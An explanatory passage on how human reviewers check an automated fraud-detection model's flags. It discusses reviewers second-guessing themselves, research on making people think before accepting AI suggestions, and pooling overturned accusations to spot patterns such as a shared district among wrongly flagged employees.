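Five reviewers correctly identified a cheat, then changed their minds after the score agreed with them, which is harder to explain. They may have read the file again, or they may distrust the software so much that its agreement made them doubt themselves. With only five cases, the platform should ask them why they changed their minds before it draws any conclusion.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, including one that required them to make a decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. If a platform lets reviewers choose their own screen layout, they may therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

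A first judgement may not be independent if the software has already influenced the reviewer. Reviewers know that the software flagged nearly every file they receive, which is one more reason to mix in unflagged drivers. Two colleagues who learned the job from the model's past flags may also share its tendencies, so a second opinion adds most when it comes from someone who learned to investigate fraud elsewhere.

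Even a team that reverses every wrong accusation can miss the pattern behind them. In the warehouse, a reviewer could clear 30 employees one by one because the camera footage showed nothing, without noticing that they all lived far away. Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should report such patterns, but each reviewer sees only a few of the cases. Somebody therefore has to analyse the reversals together, comparing the employees the software wrongly flagged with those it didn't flag. If most of the cleared employees live in the same district, a specialist knows which input to change when rerunning the model.
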